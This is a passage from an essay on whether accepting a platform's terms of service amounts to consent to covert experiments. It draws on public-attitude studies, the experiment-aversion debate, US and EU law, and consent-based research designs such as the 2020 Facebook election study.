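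These reactions reflected a disagreement about what Facebook is. Some commenters saw it as a place to keep up with family, while others saw it as a neutral carrier of messages, an advertising business that sells its users' attention, or simply a company's private property. Hiding posts seems like tampering with the mail to someone who thinks of Facebook as a postal service, but like editing to someone who thinks of it as a magazine. Both kinds of commenter were surprised that anyone saw it differently.

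The comments cannot show how common each view was. Hallinan and colleagues did not report how many comments belonged to each group, and a single article supplied 850 comments, or 30% of the total. People who are indifferent to a news story also seldom comment on it. The Guardian's poll of its readers, which Hallinan and colleagues also cite, has a similar weakness because readers chose whether to answer. In it, 61% said the study had surprised them, 84% had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts, though many may not have done so.

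Hallinan and colleagues conclude that relying on terms of service for implicit consent is "unpopular among the commenting public", and their evidence supports little more than that. They suggest that people might react better to a study they had specifically opted into, even if its design stayed hidden. This arrangement would be close to authorised deception.

### A survey of social media users

Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit for *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. This sample probably leans the opposite way from the commenters, since everyone in it had volunteered for research.

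Respondents said which techniques they thought academics had used on social media, rated four published experiments, and then rated how much each of nine features of a study affected their concern about it. More respondents called participants' awareness of the study extremely important (38.3%) than any other feature. For the type of data, the figure was 21.2%, and for the length of data collection, 11.2%. Awareness also mattered more than the study's purpose or impact. With a sample this size, chance could move the 38.3% by about four points either way, which is too little to erase its lead over the type of data.

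However, Straub and colleagues interpret "awareness" as covering both asking for consent beforehand and disclosing the details afterwards, so someone who called awareness extremely important might have been content with a debriefing. People valued awareness but still rated the four real experiments as somewhat acceptable on average. Liberals rated them about 0.37 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale.

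It is less clear which practices troubled people. Straub writes in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, a letter responding to Weiss's article about experiments on freelancers, that many users find it ethically troubling when researchers deploy bots or send private messages. The survey's published figures do not show this. About 66% of participants thought that academics had used fake accounts and 52% that they had sent private messages, but these figures measure what people believed researchers did, not whether they objected. Participants did care whether researchers messaged users privately or replied to them in public, but cared less whether a person or an automated account did it.

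### Disliking the experiment or disliking what it does

Meyer and colleagues argue that people object to experiments even when they would accept either of the things being compared. They tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director would put up posters, and others that an experiment would assign patients at random to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges averaged 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74. People with science degrees and healthcare workers reacted in much the same way.

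In the four studies where the researchers classified participants' explanations, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although neither description mentioned consent. Perhaps people who feel uneasy about an experiment give lack of consent as the reason. If so, some of the anger about consent in 2014 may have been about the experiment itself.

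Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached the opposite conclusion. In six studies, participants judged either a company's policy change or an experiment testing it. If people accepted every policy in the experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself. In an Esade interview, *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People don't mind if the employer tests a €5 reward on some of them, but they object to a test of a fine for staying away because they dislike the fine.

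Simonsohn thinks Facebook's mistake was giving people sadder feeds, and that users would have objected even more if it had made everyone's feed sadder. A survey by Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, which Hallinan and colleagues cite, also suggests that people objected to the sadder feeds. Shortly after the news broke, respondents were more willing to support a version of the study that only added cheerful posts, even though it would also have been an undisclosed experiment on mood.

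The two teams then argued about statistics. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine a restaurant that gives each diner a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, serving everyone the same dessert is a problem for 30% of them, but choosing at random is a problem for 60%, even though none of them dislikes experiments. So the right comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less.

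Meyer and colleagues could not compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they liked less, because each participant rated only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison for seven of the nine scenarios. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured how closely the two ratings agreed, and paired the original ratings to match that level of agreement. In those scenarios, the policies averaged about 3.95 and the experiments 3.48. The estimated average for each person's less-liked policy was 3.44, close to the average for the experiments, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared.

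Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, replaced the estimate with a direct measurement. They asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, with these average results:

| Scenario | Both policies | Each person's less-liked policy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 |
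| Blood pressure drugs | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Consumer genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| Retirement savings | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| Driverless cars | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 |

In every scenario except driverless cars, people rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. The dessert problem therefore explains only part of the original gap. Across the five scenarios, 44% of people ranked the experiment worst of the three options, but 37% ranked it best.

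Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies in several Western countries and found the effect only in the one that copied the original exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. The other six changed the wording and gave people more ways to respond. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that these studies changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. Participants who had to judge several hospitals on six scales each may have stopped paying attention.

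For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. They found no clear aversion to trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could think doctors already knew what worked. They also mention separate work in which many people objected to such trials even after reading that researchers would obtain consent, so a platform that properly asked permission would still have some critics.

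On balance, a real minority dislikes some experiments simply because they are experiments, most clearly in medicine. The anger at Facebook or OkCupid can't be dismissed as this kind of dislike. Both teams accept that people object to an experiment when they object to something in it, and few people would have liked a company to give everyone a sadder feed or a false match score. The finding that people accept a deceptive corporate experiment if they accept its parts is harder to reconcile with the claim that the public insists on consent. But those participants were judging a company from outside, with the whole experiment described to them, unlike a user who finds out two years later.

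Moral disapproval in a survey may also be a poor guide to what people would choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought that an experiment comparing two ways of running it was the morally best option. When a different group made a choice that could decide how the programme treated 200 actual households, 72% chose the experiment. Some of them had an extra reason to want the information, because they could earn money later by predicting the results. They were also choosing for other people, so their choices may not show whether they would accept being part of the experiment themselves.

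### What people count as consent

*Commonsense Consent* (2020), by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, found that most lay participants thought a person who agreed to something because of someone else's lie had still consented. The study used more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Its results contradict part of what critics of accepted terms often assume, which is that ordinary people agree with philosophers that deception and ignorance undermine consent.

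An unread clause differs slightly from a surgeon's lie about his experience, because the surgeon's patient at least knows that she is agreeing to an operation. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied unread terms in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020). Their participants read about customers who signed a contract after a seller lied to them about the deal, without reading the fine print that contradicted the lie. Lay participants, unlike people with legal training, tended to think that the customers had consented to the contract as written.

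Many people seem to think that signing a contract counts as consent even if the signer hasn't read it, much like the commenters who blamed Facebook's users for being naive. Common sense therefore doesn't clearly reject consent by fine print. This gives the first premise of the argument from accepted terms some popular support, but doesn't show that the premise is true. Radin would say that these people have absorbed a bad idea from the contracts themselves.

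It also supports the defense of platforms less than it seems to. People can say that a customer consented and still think the seller cheated her. Anyone who holds both views accepts the first premise, but by "consent" they mean something weaker than informed consent. They reject the fourth premise because they don't believe such consent makes the seller's conduct acceptable.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also found that fine print made people less inclined to complain, take legal action or warn others about the seller. A company therefore can't take its users' silence as approval, because its terms may be one reason they are silent.

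### Instacart's price tests

Instacart is an American company that delivers groceries from supermarkets. In December 2025 the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news outlet More Perfect Union published *Same Cart, Different Price*, an investigation of its prices. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same products from the same stores on Instacart at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Washington, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

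Instacart replied that retailers were running short, random price tests, as shops have long done in their aisles, and that the prices did not depend on who the shopper was. This answered the worst suspicion, that software was estimating how much each person could afford. Random assignment also weakens the investigators' estimate that the differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year, because a household would lose that much only if it kept getting the high prices, and it would get some of the low ones too.

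Despite this explanation, politicians criticised the tests, and Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. On 22 December, less than two weeks after the report came out, Instacart stopped letting retailers test item prices on its platform and acknowledged that the tests had led customers to question the prices they saw.

This looks like a natural example of Meyer's effect. If Safeway had charged everyone $4.79 for eggs, people might have grumbled, but it would hardly have been national news, and nobody would have minded $3.99. Yet many people minded when Safeway charged customers one price or the other at random. They may have been objecting to two customers of the same shop paying different amounts for the same eggs. *Critical Condition* found that people tolerate unequal outcomes in experiments, but supermarket shoppers are used to the same shelf price for everybody.

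The shoppers also agreed to more than Facebook's users had, because they saw the price of the eggs and chose to pay it. Like the visitors who see a green button, they did not know that other people were seeing something else. Knowing this would give the visitors no reason to act differently, but a shopper who knew that the eggs were 80 cents cheaper on a neighbour's phone might have waited, complained or asked the neighbour to order them.

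### Being surprised, offended or wronged

The Guardian readers who were surprised by Facebook's study had probably not knowingly agreed to it, even if they had clicked to accept the terms. People who had knowingly agreed to let Facebook hide cheerful posts and study their mood might not have expected it in a particular week, but they would not have been surprised that such a study existed. The readers' surprise also counts against the claim that they had given blanket assent.

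People's lack of surprise at manipulation is weak evidence that they consented to it. The commenters who called Facebook's users naive had expected the company to manipulate people, but they had not permitted it, just as a shopkeeper who expects some shoplifting has not permitted it. If expecting a practice were enough to permit it, a company could gain permission by behaving badly until nobody was surprised.

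Offence shows what people care about, and so what many of them would have refused if asked, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone has violated their rights. Some people are offended by a comparison of two sensible hospital checklists, while others are not offended by being lied to, because they expect it of companies or think they should have read the small print.

Whether a company has wronged people depends on what it did to them and what they had permitted, even if they never learn of it. If shoppers have a good complaint against Instacart, the one who paid $4.79 for eggs and doesn't follow the news has the same complaint as the one who read the report and deleted the app. Facebook's experiment included so few of its users that hardly any of the people who wrote angry comments about it can have been subjects, and most of the people whose feeds Facebook changed probably never commented.

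## How the law treats accepted terms

Suppose an American and a German join the same social network and click "agree" without reading the terms. The terms include the mood clause discussed earlier, which lets the platform change which posts people see in order to study their moods, and a clause requiring users to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Under American contract law, both clauses may well bind the American. But her agreement would give the platform little defense if a regulator accused it of deceiving her. Under European data protection law, the German has probably not consented to any use of his data.

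### When a click makes a contract

American courts can hold users to terms they never read, provided the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user then did something that unambiguously showed assent. In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to people who had bought alarm equipment online. It held that the purchase page had not bound the customers, partly because the lettering on the "Place order" button was about twice the size of the grey notice about the terms. SimpliSafe had made a warning about saved credit card details far easier to see, so it evidently knew how to make a notice conspicuous.

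Many disputes concern web pages where the user never clicks "I agree", but a line near the button states that buying something or creating an account counts as accepting the terms. *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a guide by the law firm Proskauer, calls these pages "sign-in wraps".

In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) discusses two federal rulings from October 2026 with opposite outcomes. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, a man had opened an account with the chatbot Grok by clicking "Sign up with email". The judge held that the terms did not bind him, because the notice about them was at the very bottom of the screen and he had no reason to read that far once he had clicked. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a user of the social network X had clicked "Got It" on a pop-up announcing new terms, and the judge held that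 this was enough to accept them. Goldman doubts that it was, because nothing in the pop-up told users that the button signalled agreement, a point Chen had no lawyer to argue.

Courts can reach different results even for the same company. ClassPass, which sells subscriptions to fitness classes, lost *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) in the Ninth Circuit because the customer had never unambiguously agreed to its terms. In April 2026, a lower court in California held another customer to ClassPass's terms, although the screens were fairly similar. Goldman complains in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* that the judge relied on what consumers would understand without citing evidence of it.

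The lack of evidence matters most in a case like *Alba v. Harbor Freight*, decided in July 2026. A shopper on a tool shop's website clicked "Reject All Cookies". Small print in the cookie banner stated that anyone who clicked any of its buttons, or kept browsing, accepted the shop's terms, and the judge held the shopper to those terms. Goldman, in *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*, would bet that most people would be shocked to learn this, which a survey could easily test.

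In all these cases the companies wanted to control where a dispute would be heard. SpaceXAI, ClassPass and Harbor Freight wanted arbitration, and X wanted Chen to sue in Texas instead of New York. None of the judges had to decide whether a user had permitted the company to do something to them. A company that wins such a case has shown at most that a sensible person would have noticed a link to some terms. That is close to what Llewellyn called blanket assent, and it does not show that anyone knew about a mood experiment.

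Terms also bind only the people who accept them. A man was badly hurt in a crash during an Uber ride that his wife had ordered. He had never opened an account, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that Uber could not force him into arbitration, according to Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says*. Friends whose posts a platform uses in an experiment are in a weaker position than his, since most of them have their own accounts.

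### Clauses that courts refuse to enforce

Even when a contract exists, a court can refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, which roughly means that the customer had no real choice about it and that it is unreasonably one-sided. Californian courts look for both elements, but more of one can make up for less of the other. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a survey of Californian cases, notes that online buyers can only take the terms or leave them. The first element is therefore nearly always present online, and the argument is usually about how unfair the clause is.

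In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Ticketmaster's arbitration clause was too unfair to enforce. Under the clause, rulings in a few test cases could bind customers who had taken no part in them. Ticketmaster had also reserved the right to change its terms without notice and apply the changes to old disputes.

But unconscionability has limits. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court decided that California could not treat class-action bans in consumer arbitration agreements as generally unconscionable, so most such bans survive. One of the SimpliSafe customers had later clicked through a form that both sides agreed did create a contract. Its terms referred to the rules of an arbitration organisation, under which the arbitrator decides which disputes are covered. Although a customer had to take several steps to find this out, the judges held that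 he had "clearly and unmistakably" accepted it, and they sent all his claims to arbitration.

Arguing that the mood clause is unconscionable would do little to help a user who objects to it. If a court agreed and struck the clause out, the platform would lose one possible defence, but the user would still have to show that the experiment broke some other law.

### Fine print and misleading impressions

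The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Fine print may fail to correct a misleading impression under the policy, so an accurate clause in the terms is not a defence in itself.

The retailer Sears learned this in 2009. It had invited visitors to its websites to join an online community, and paid them $10 if they installed "research software" and kept it for at least a month. Sears told them the software would confidentially track their "online browsing", but it recorded almost everything they did on the internet, including what they put in their baskets at other shops, their bank statements, their drug prescriptions, and the senders and subject lines of their webmail.

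Sears had disclosed all this in the licence agreement, which appeared near the end of the sign-up process in a box that showed ten lines at a time. The description of what the software did began at about the 75th line. Everyone who joined had ticked a box stating that they had read and accepted the agreement.

That was a strong position under contract law, much stronger than relying on an unnoticed link at the bottom of a page. The FTC still accused Sears of deception, because people who had heard only about "browsing" would not have expected the software to read their bank statements. Sears settled and had to destroy the data. If it offered such software again, it would have to explain the tracking prominently on a separate screen before any licence agreement, and get people's express consent.

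No judge tested the FTC's reasoning in the Sears case, which rested partly on what Sears had told people. The case is therefore a close match for OkCupid's false scores and for the fake reset button that New York accuses TikTok of using. A claim that Facebook's emotion experiment was deceptive would instead have to rest on the company's silence. Grimmelmann argues that experimenting on users without informing them may be a deceptive practice, and sometimes an unfair one. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that reasonable users assumed Facebook wasn't running such experiments and would have cared if they had known. Many people who commented on the news in 2014 had assumed it wasn't, though a court would want better evidence than comments.

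Unfairness is a separate charge that does not depend on misleading anyone. Kuhs (2016) quotes the test in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing*: the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Users can hardly avoid a covert experiment, and the mood clause changes little if nobody sees it. Substantial injury is harder to show, because the FTC's policy is that emotional distress alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A gloomy week would probably not count, but evidence of self-harm might.

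Consent can still matter in these cases, because people are unlikely to have been deceived by a practice they understood and chose. But the company must actually have told them about the practice, as the FTC required Sears to do.

Even when accepted terms don't excuse a deception, they may still protect the company from claims by most of the people it deceived. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024) reports that the FTC pursues a few dozen cases of online fraud a year out of hundreds of thousands of reports. State laws let victims sue for themselves, but many companies' terms require each customer to go to arbitration alone. Few people will do that over a few dollars, let alone a few days of low mood. An arbitration clause doesn't bind a state attorney general, which is one reason cases like New York's against TikTok matter.

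### Consent to the use of personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If a company asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must make the request clearly distinguishable from them. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The mood clause fails nearly all of these requirements if it is included in general terms that users have to accept as a whole.

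Hunter objected that Facebook's permission to use people's data did not include permission to change their feeds. EU law separates the two less sharply. Under the regulation, a platform that uses someone's account details to decide which posts to hide from them is processing their personal data, and it needs a legal basis to do that.

However, consent is only one of six legal bases, and companies often prefer another. In 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, began to argue that it needed to process people's data to perform its contract with them. On this view, the terms matter because they define the service, whether or not users have consented to anything. The German competition authority objected to Meta combining people's Facebook data with data from their use of Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice.

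In July 2023 the Court rejected most of Meta's argument. Processing is necessary for a contract only if the company could not provide the main service without it, and the Court doubted that even personalised content met this test. The Court also said that a dominant company can obtain free and valid consent, but only if users can refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need and still use the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those uses.

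Kang and McCosker found almost the opposite in the terms of 13 platforms, where users could refuse one practice only by leaving. A social network doesn't need a mood experiment to function, since Facebook ran for years without one. A platform that wanted to rely on its users' consent would therefore have to ask about the experiment separately and let those who said no keep their accounts.

The company might instead claim a "legitimate interest" in running the experiment, another of the six bases, which does not require consent. It must weigh that interest against those of its users, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. This could easily justify a test of two page layouts, but it would be much harder to justify a test of whether hiding cheerful posts makes people sad. The Court held in the same case that users of a free network cannot reasonably expect it to personalise advertisements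 without their consent, and they have even less reason to expect such an experiment, because far more people know about personalised advertisements.

The GDPR's consent rules are somewhat looser for scientific research. Its preamble says that researchers can't always describe a project fully when they collect data, and lets people consent to certain areas of research if the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. This leaves some room for the kind of advance consent used in authorised deception, but not for a company that ignores those standards.

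Since 2023, the definition of consent in California's privacy statute has expressly excluded "acceptance of a general or broad terms of use" that describes the use of personal information alongside unrelated matters. It also excludes agreement that a company gets through dark patterns, which are page designs that impair people's choices.

This is the most direct legal rejection of the first premise, but its practical effect is limited. California law mostly lets companies use data until people object, and requires consent only for certain uses, such as selling the data of someone under 16. A platform that experiments on adults' feeds may never need what the statute calls consent. A California judge could therefore consistently hold that a user's click formed a contract but was not consent under the statute.

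### Laws against manipulation

Data protection law addresses manipulation only indirectly, by regulating the data a company uses. The EU also has laws that address manipulation directly, and consent plays a much smaller role in them.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, with an exception for small companies. Platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article makes no exception for users who have agreed to such a design. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue tick misled people about which accounts it had verified. X could not have avoided that finding by having users accept terms that explained what the tick meant.

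It is less clear whether Article 25 would cover a mood experiment. Hiding posts changes what appears in an interface, but the law's examples are about steering people towards particular choices, such as by making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. The article also doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices.

That directive probably matters more to ordinary users. It bans companies from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions, and it treats hiding important information, or giving it unclearly, as misleading. The Commission interprets "decisions" to include continuing to scroll. Much as in the Sears case, a clause deep in the terms would not excuse a company that had given its customers a false impression. A fake safety tool would be a strong case for using the directive, since a person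 who believes the tool works may stay on the app because of it.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and materially distort their behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban doesn't require intention, since it applies whether distorting behaviour is the objective or the effect. The largest companies can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover.

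Facebook's 2012 experiment would probably not have broken this rule. Its average effect was tiny, and its word-counting program may be too simple to count as an AI system. A modern recommendation system that learns to keep a depressed teenager watching videos about despair is much more likely to break it, though a regulator would still have to show that the system used a manipulative technique and that significant harm was likely.

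Consent has a limited role in the AI Act. According to the preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that follows medical standards and has, for example, the patient's explicit consent. Hypnosis that a patient requests to stop smoking could therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy, and they treat consent as relevant to that distinction in some cases. But someone who clicked past the mood clause has not agreed to anything comparable to the patient's treatment, and the Act contains no general rule that consent makes a harmful technique lawful.

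The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, partly because the existing rules overlap and leave gaps. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. As of December 2026, the Act has no legal force and cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### Whether research rules apply to companies

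None of these laws was written mainly for experiments. In the United States, the law written for that purpose is the Common Rule, which did not apply to Facebook because no federal money was involved. Grimmelmann thinks a Maryland law covers experiments done without federal money.

In 2002 Maryland passed House Bill 917, which requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even if the regulations themselves would not cover it. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained in a letter to the governor that the bill was meant to extend the rules to research without federal funding. The provision was still in the state's code in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes*.

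Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry concluded in a letter to a later attorney general, Douglas Gansler, that Facebook and OkCupid were "in blatant violation of Maryland law", because both had users in Maryland and neither had informed consent or an ethics board's approval. Grimmelmann had also asked both companies for the minutes of their ethics boards, which the law entitles anyone to see. Facebook refused and OkCupid didn't answer, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, and he took this as an admission that they had no boards. Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law applied to this kind of research.

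If Grimmelmann is right, the terms of service are no defence, because the Maryland law applies the Common Rule's requirements for informed consent, and Chiong points out that blanket terms do not meet them.

The best-known objection is that this would make everyone a lawbreaker. According to Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*, a blog that tries out two headlines would need an ethics board, and so would a film studio that surveys an audience after a screening or a company that asks people whether they prefer Coke or Pepsi.

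These examples are weaker than they look. The Common Rule exempts many taste tests and most ordinary surveys, and the Maryland Attorney General's letter confirmed that the federal exemptions still apply in Maryland. The headline test is probably not "research" in the legal sense. The federal definition covers only systematic investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and a test of which of a blog's two headlines gets more clicks is not designed to do that.

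Techdirt uses the same definition to defend Facebook, arguing that the company wanted to improve its service and published the results as an afterthought. This argument is hard to accept for an experiment that Facebook designed with academics to settle a disagreement among psychologists. It is a better defence of OkCupid, which was mainly testing its own formula, though Rudder also drew general conclusions about how people behave.

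But this reading of the law is awkward, because a company that manipulates its users' moods may escape the rules if it keeps the findings to itself, yet needs an ethics board if it publishes them. Grimmelmann worries about a related loophole he calls "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids its own ethics board by leaving enough of the work to a company. Closing that loophole would not affect companies that work alone and publish nothing.

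Facebook could also argue that it carried out the experiment in California, not Maryland. Some scholars think the Maryland law is unconstitutional, according to Bit by Bit's *Respect for Law and Public Interest*. And the law, as reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), lets the attorney general go to court "to prevent" unlawful research, which is of little use after a week-long experiment has ended. Gansler promised to review the complaint, but no lawsuit is known to have followed, so Grimmelmann's reading, though plausible, remains untested.

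In 2019, US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which would have applied to online services with more than 100 million users. These companies would have needed each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. The bill expressly ruled out getting that consent through a general contract or service agreement. Companies would also have had to set up independent review boards to approve experiments in advance, and to tell users and the public at least every 90 days which experiments they were running.

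The objection about trivial tests applies more strongly to this bill than to Maryland's law. The bill defined behavioural research to include the study of "overt or observable actions", whether or not the study sought general knowledge. Read literally, that covers clicks on a green button, and asking every user's permission for every such test would either stop the testing or show people constant pop-ups. An exemption for tests that carry no more risk than ordinary use of the service would have helped. Warner and other senators introduced new versions in 2021 and 2023, but none became law.

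### What the law can show about ethics

When a judge holds that a click made a contract, she is applying a rule meant to let businesses know which agreements they can rely on. The rule may be a sensible way to decide whether someone can sue in New York, but it was never meant for deciding whether that person willingly let a company experiment on her.

An experiment can also be lawful for reasons that have nothing to do with the people in it. The Hastings Center notes that whether federal research rules apply depends on who pays for a study or where it takes place. If Grimmelmann is right about Maryland's law, Facebook broke it when it hid a friend's cheerful post from a user in Baltimore, but perhaps broke no law when it did the same to a user in a state without such a law.

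Illegality is also an unreliable guide to whether a study was wrong. A researcher in Maryland who publishes a general finding about button colours without asking anyone whether the study was exempt may have broken the rules without wronging anybody.

Still, some laws are better evidence than others. Legislators in the EU and California considered what people understand when they accept long terms, and both decided that acceptance does not count as consent to the use of their data. They could be wrong, and they also had other aims, such as limiting the power of large companies. But they made a considered judgement about the question the first premise raises, which the courts in the arbitration cases did not. Congress has never decided that platforms may experiment on people without their knowledge. The failure of the DETOUR bill was not such a decision, because most bills fail without a vote.

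## Other ways to obtain permission and oversight

Eight years after its emotion experiment, Facebook again changed people's feeds for research, this time after asking them first. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, the company and outside academics ran experiments on how the two platforms affected people during a presidential election.

### Asking people to join a particular study

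In August 2020, users saw an invitation at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Those who clicked reached a consent form, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reproduce in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The form warned that over the next four months people might see more or fewer advertisements of certain kinds, posts on certain topics, or posts from particular friends, but did not say which change any one person would get. It also said that the researchers would link survey answers to people's activity on the platforms and to public records, such as whether they had voted. Participants would earn at least $30 and could leave at any time without consequences. The enrolment questionnaire lists 309,243 consenting users.

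With this form, the first three premises of the argument from accepted terms largely hold, because people had a separate choice, knew the purpose and the kinds of change, and knew that the details would stay hidden. But Facebook (2020) asked for explicit consent only to analyse data about individuals, and said it would also study aggregated data on its users.

One experiment replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a 2023 summary from IDDP at George Washington University. The researchers found no evidence that the newest-first feed changed political attitudes. In another experiment, participants agreed to stop using their accounts, which nobody can do unknowingly. *The Effect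 of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports that the final survey for the deactivation experiment reached 17,800 Facebook users and 13,480 Instagram users.

The main scientific drawback of asking for permission is that people who agree differ from people who don't. Liberals agreed more often, so the researchers began inviting more moderates and conservatives, and later weighted the answers to match the population of users. But weighting corrects only for what researchers have measured. Suppose half of all users trust the platform, and a new feed raises anger by two points among them and by six among everyone else. The true average increase is four points. If 80% of the volunteers trust the platform, the estimate will be 2.8 points, and balancing the sample by party won't help unless party is correlated with trust.

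Researchers can also ask users for consent without involving the platform. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, in an experiment they describe in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Hancock, had also worked on the emotion experiment. Volunteers from two survey websites consented and installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened X, a language model scored the political posts in their feed for hostility towards the other party or towards democratic rules. For some volunteers the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and for others it added about 11 a day. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

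After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. People also rated their current mood on sliders inside the feed. Hiding hostile posts lowered anger by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four, and adding them raised both by similar amounts. The final survey did not detect these effects on mood.

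The volunteers knew they were in a study, but the researchers had told them only the essentials about its purpose. About 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, although this includes the control groups, whose feeds had not changed. The rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This suggests that an influence can stay hidden from people who have agreed to be in an experiment, which is good evidence for the third premise. By asking 1,256 people how they felt, the researchers also learned more about mood than Facebook had from counting words in the posts of 689,003 people who had not agreed to any specific study.

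Those 1,256 came from more than 5,600 people who began the screening. Many of the rest had a phone or browser that could not run the extension, and others saw too little political content to be useful. Each person who finished received $20.

Piccardi and colleagues argue that their study created no extra risk because the posts they added were already on X. This is unconvincing, since the extension showed the posts to people who might never have seen them, and it made those people angrier. A consent form should mention this risk, and that leaving a study may not undo its effects. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a 2023 experiment with 4,965 users in which the effects of X's algorithm lasted after people went back to a chronological feed.

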